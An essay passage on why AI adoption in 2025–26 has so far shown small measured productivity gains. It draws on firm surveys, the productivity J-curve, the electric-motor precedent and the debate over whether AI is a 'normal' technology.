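The jump that programmers reported in the winter of 2025–26 does not appear in the figures for all firms. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May. We should expect this if different kinds of work have different usefulness thresholds. For example, a restaurant doesn't need a coding agent, however reliable the agent becomes. But the survey would also miss a large change in firms that already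 used AI, because it counts a firm as a user whether one employee drafts emails with AI or agents write all its software.

Firms have become fairly good at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes an analysis in which AI adoption first fell short of firms' plans, then exceeded them, and roughly matched them by late 2025. In the months to May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and 24.6% were using it that autumn.

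Many firms that did not invest in AI held back because they doubted the technology. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American finance chiefs, most of them in November and December 2025. About 41% of their firms had not invested in AI in 2025. Of those, 42% said the technology was too immature, 36% said their workers were not trained to use it, and 36% had concerns about privacy. Only 7% said they were unimpressed by it. About 85% of all the firms planned to invest in 2026, so roughly two thirds of those that had not invested must have intended to start. They may have expected AI to mature quickly, or not wanted to be left behind.

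### Small gains so far

Most firms say AI has not yet changed much for them. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and 89% said AI had not affected their firm's productivity (sales per employee) over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.25%. In the Census survey for the same winter, 95.7% of firms said AI had not affected how many people they employed.

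Even good tools would have effects this small if people rarely used them. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If everyone at a firm used it that much in a 40-hour week, and worked twice as fast during those hours, the firm would produce less than 4% more. Sales might rise by even less, because people could spend some of the time they saved on better presentations or going home early. But such low use may itself be a sign that the tools aren't very useful.

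The finance chiefs said AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025, a larger gain than their firms' sales would suggest. Baslandze and colleagues also calculated the gain indirectly, by subtracting the growth in employment from the percentage growth in revenue that each finance chief credited to AI, and got only 0.6%. For 2026, the finance chiefs expected a gain of 3.0%, while the same calculation applied to their forecasts gave 1.8%.

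The researchers' explanation is that work done better in one year brings in revenue the next. This fits the numbers, since the gain reported for 2025 equals the gain implied for 2026. But the 2026 figure is based on a forecast by the same people who reported the 2025 gain. They may overestimate how much AI helps, as the developers in METR's trial did, and expect revenue to rise to match. Sales figures for 2026 should help show which explanation is right.

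Evidence from later in 2026 is more favourable, though most of it is still self-reported. In a European Central Bank survey that June, 56% of people in the euro area who used AI at work said they completed more work, and 47% said the quality of their work improved, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains*. Workers who completed no more than before most often blamed the extra time they spent reviewing AI's output.

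The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that executives increasingly credit AI for productivity gains when they talk to investors, but the effects are not clear in national statistics. Hale's *CEOs say AI is helping their businesses be more productive* (2026) reports that chief executives see gains but lack the measures to confirm them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues reviewed the evidence and judged AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June, so it offers little evidence about the models of that autumn.

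### The J-curve and the electric motor

Economists' standard explanation for why a useful technology might show so little benefit at first is that firms have to spend money reorganising their work before they gain much from it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million worth of goods a year. The firm takes five of them off their usual jobs for a year to redesign how it handles orders. Output falls to $9.5 million with the same number of employees, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The redesign is an asset, like a new machine, but the statistics don't count it as one. The next year all 100 people return to production and the redesign makes them 8% more productive, so they produce $10.8 million. Measured productivity rises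 by 14%. The statistics make the technology look harmful in the first year and exaggerate its benefit in the second.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* found this pattern in American manufacturing, using data for 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI tended to become less productive at first, especially older firms, but early adopters that survived grew faster later. The data predate ChatGPT, and industrial AI often has to be built into a production line, so the dip may be smaller for a firm that only buys chatbot subscriptions.

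The best-known precedent is the electric motor. Power stations began selling electricity in American cities in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in the country's factories. They reached about half only around 1919. The economist Paul David argued in 1990 that much of the delay came from existing factories, which were designed for steam and which few owners would tear down while they still worked. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners who replaced only the engine with a big electric motor saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in cheaper single-storey buildings.

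Firms may have adopted AI without yet reorganizing their work around it. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that businesses are spending billions on access to AI, but executives say most have not worked out what to do next. In November 2026, economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that firms, not the technology, were setting the pace of adoption, and called the use of AI "wide but shallow" (*Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*, Central Banking, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

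Applying the J-curve to AI has two problems. First, the finance chiefs reported small gains for 2025, but firms in the middle of a costly reorganisation should have seen losses. Their planned spending for 2026 was also modest, with a median of $12,500 at firms with fewer than 500 employees and $300,000 at larger ones, so most firms probably haven't begun a reorganisation large enough to cause a dip. Second, a technology that will never be very useful also shows little benefit in its early years, so we can't tell from the small gains so far whether AI will become very useful.

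### Is AI a "normal" technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which doesn't mean its effects will be small. They distinguish inventing a technology from turning it into useful products and from getting people to adopt those products. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model, a legal research tool that uses it, and the law firms that have to be persuaded to buy the tool. The model can improve very fast while the law firms change slowly.

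People often cite the essay for the stronger claim that slow economic effects show AI is less useful than its makers say. The essay partly supports this by arguing that benchmarks can be a poor guide to usefulness and that systems can be capable without being reliable. The two men also helped write Rabanser and colleagues' study of reliability. But law firms may be slow to adopt a tool that works well for reasons of their own, so slow adoption doesn't show that the tool isn't useful.

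Narayanan and Kapoor themselves object to drawing conclusions from one disappointing product. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they wrote that interest in their earlier essay had surged after the release of GPT-5, which they found strange. They asked how good people's evidence had been if one product update could change their minds about where AI was going. The same criticism applies to people who became enthusiasts after a weekend of good results with Opus 4.5.

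The surveys suggest that both slow organisations and weak tools are holding firms back. Finance chiefs whose firms had not invested in AI cited untrained workers almost as often as immature technology. Executives say they don't know how to use the AI tools they have bought, which is an organisational problem. Workers in the euro area complain about the time they spend reviewing AI's output, which more reliable tools would reduce. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) concludes that research has not yet settled whether AI's gains are small or delayed.

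One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that adoption is slow and that capable systems can be unreliable, but rejects the comparison with earlier technologies because AI might change what it means to be human more than any of them did. This claim is about the eventual size of the effect, so slow adoption over four years is weak evidence against it.

A more practical objection is that some of the most important users don't have to wait for anyone else to reorganise. An AI company can use a new model to help develop the next one months before the first law firm agrees to try it. Carollo and colleagues observe that AI already seems to be speeding up research and development directly, including the development of AI itself. Electric motors helped factories make more motors, but didn't help engineers design better ones.
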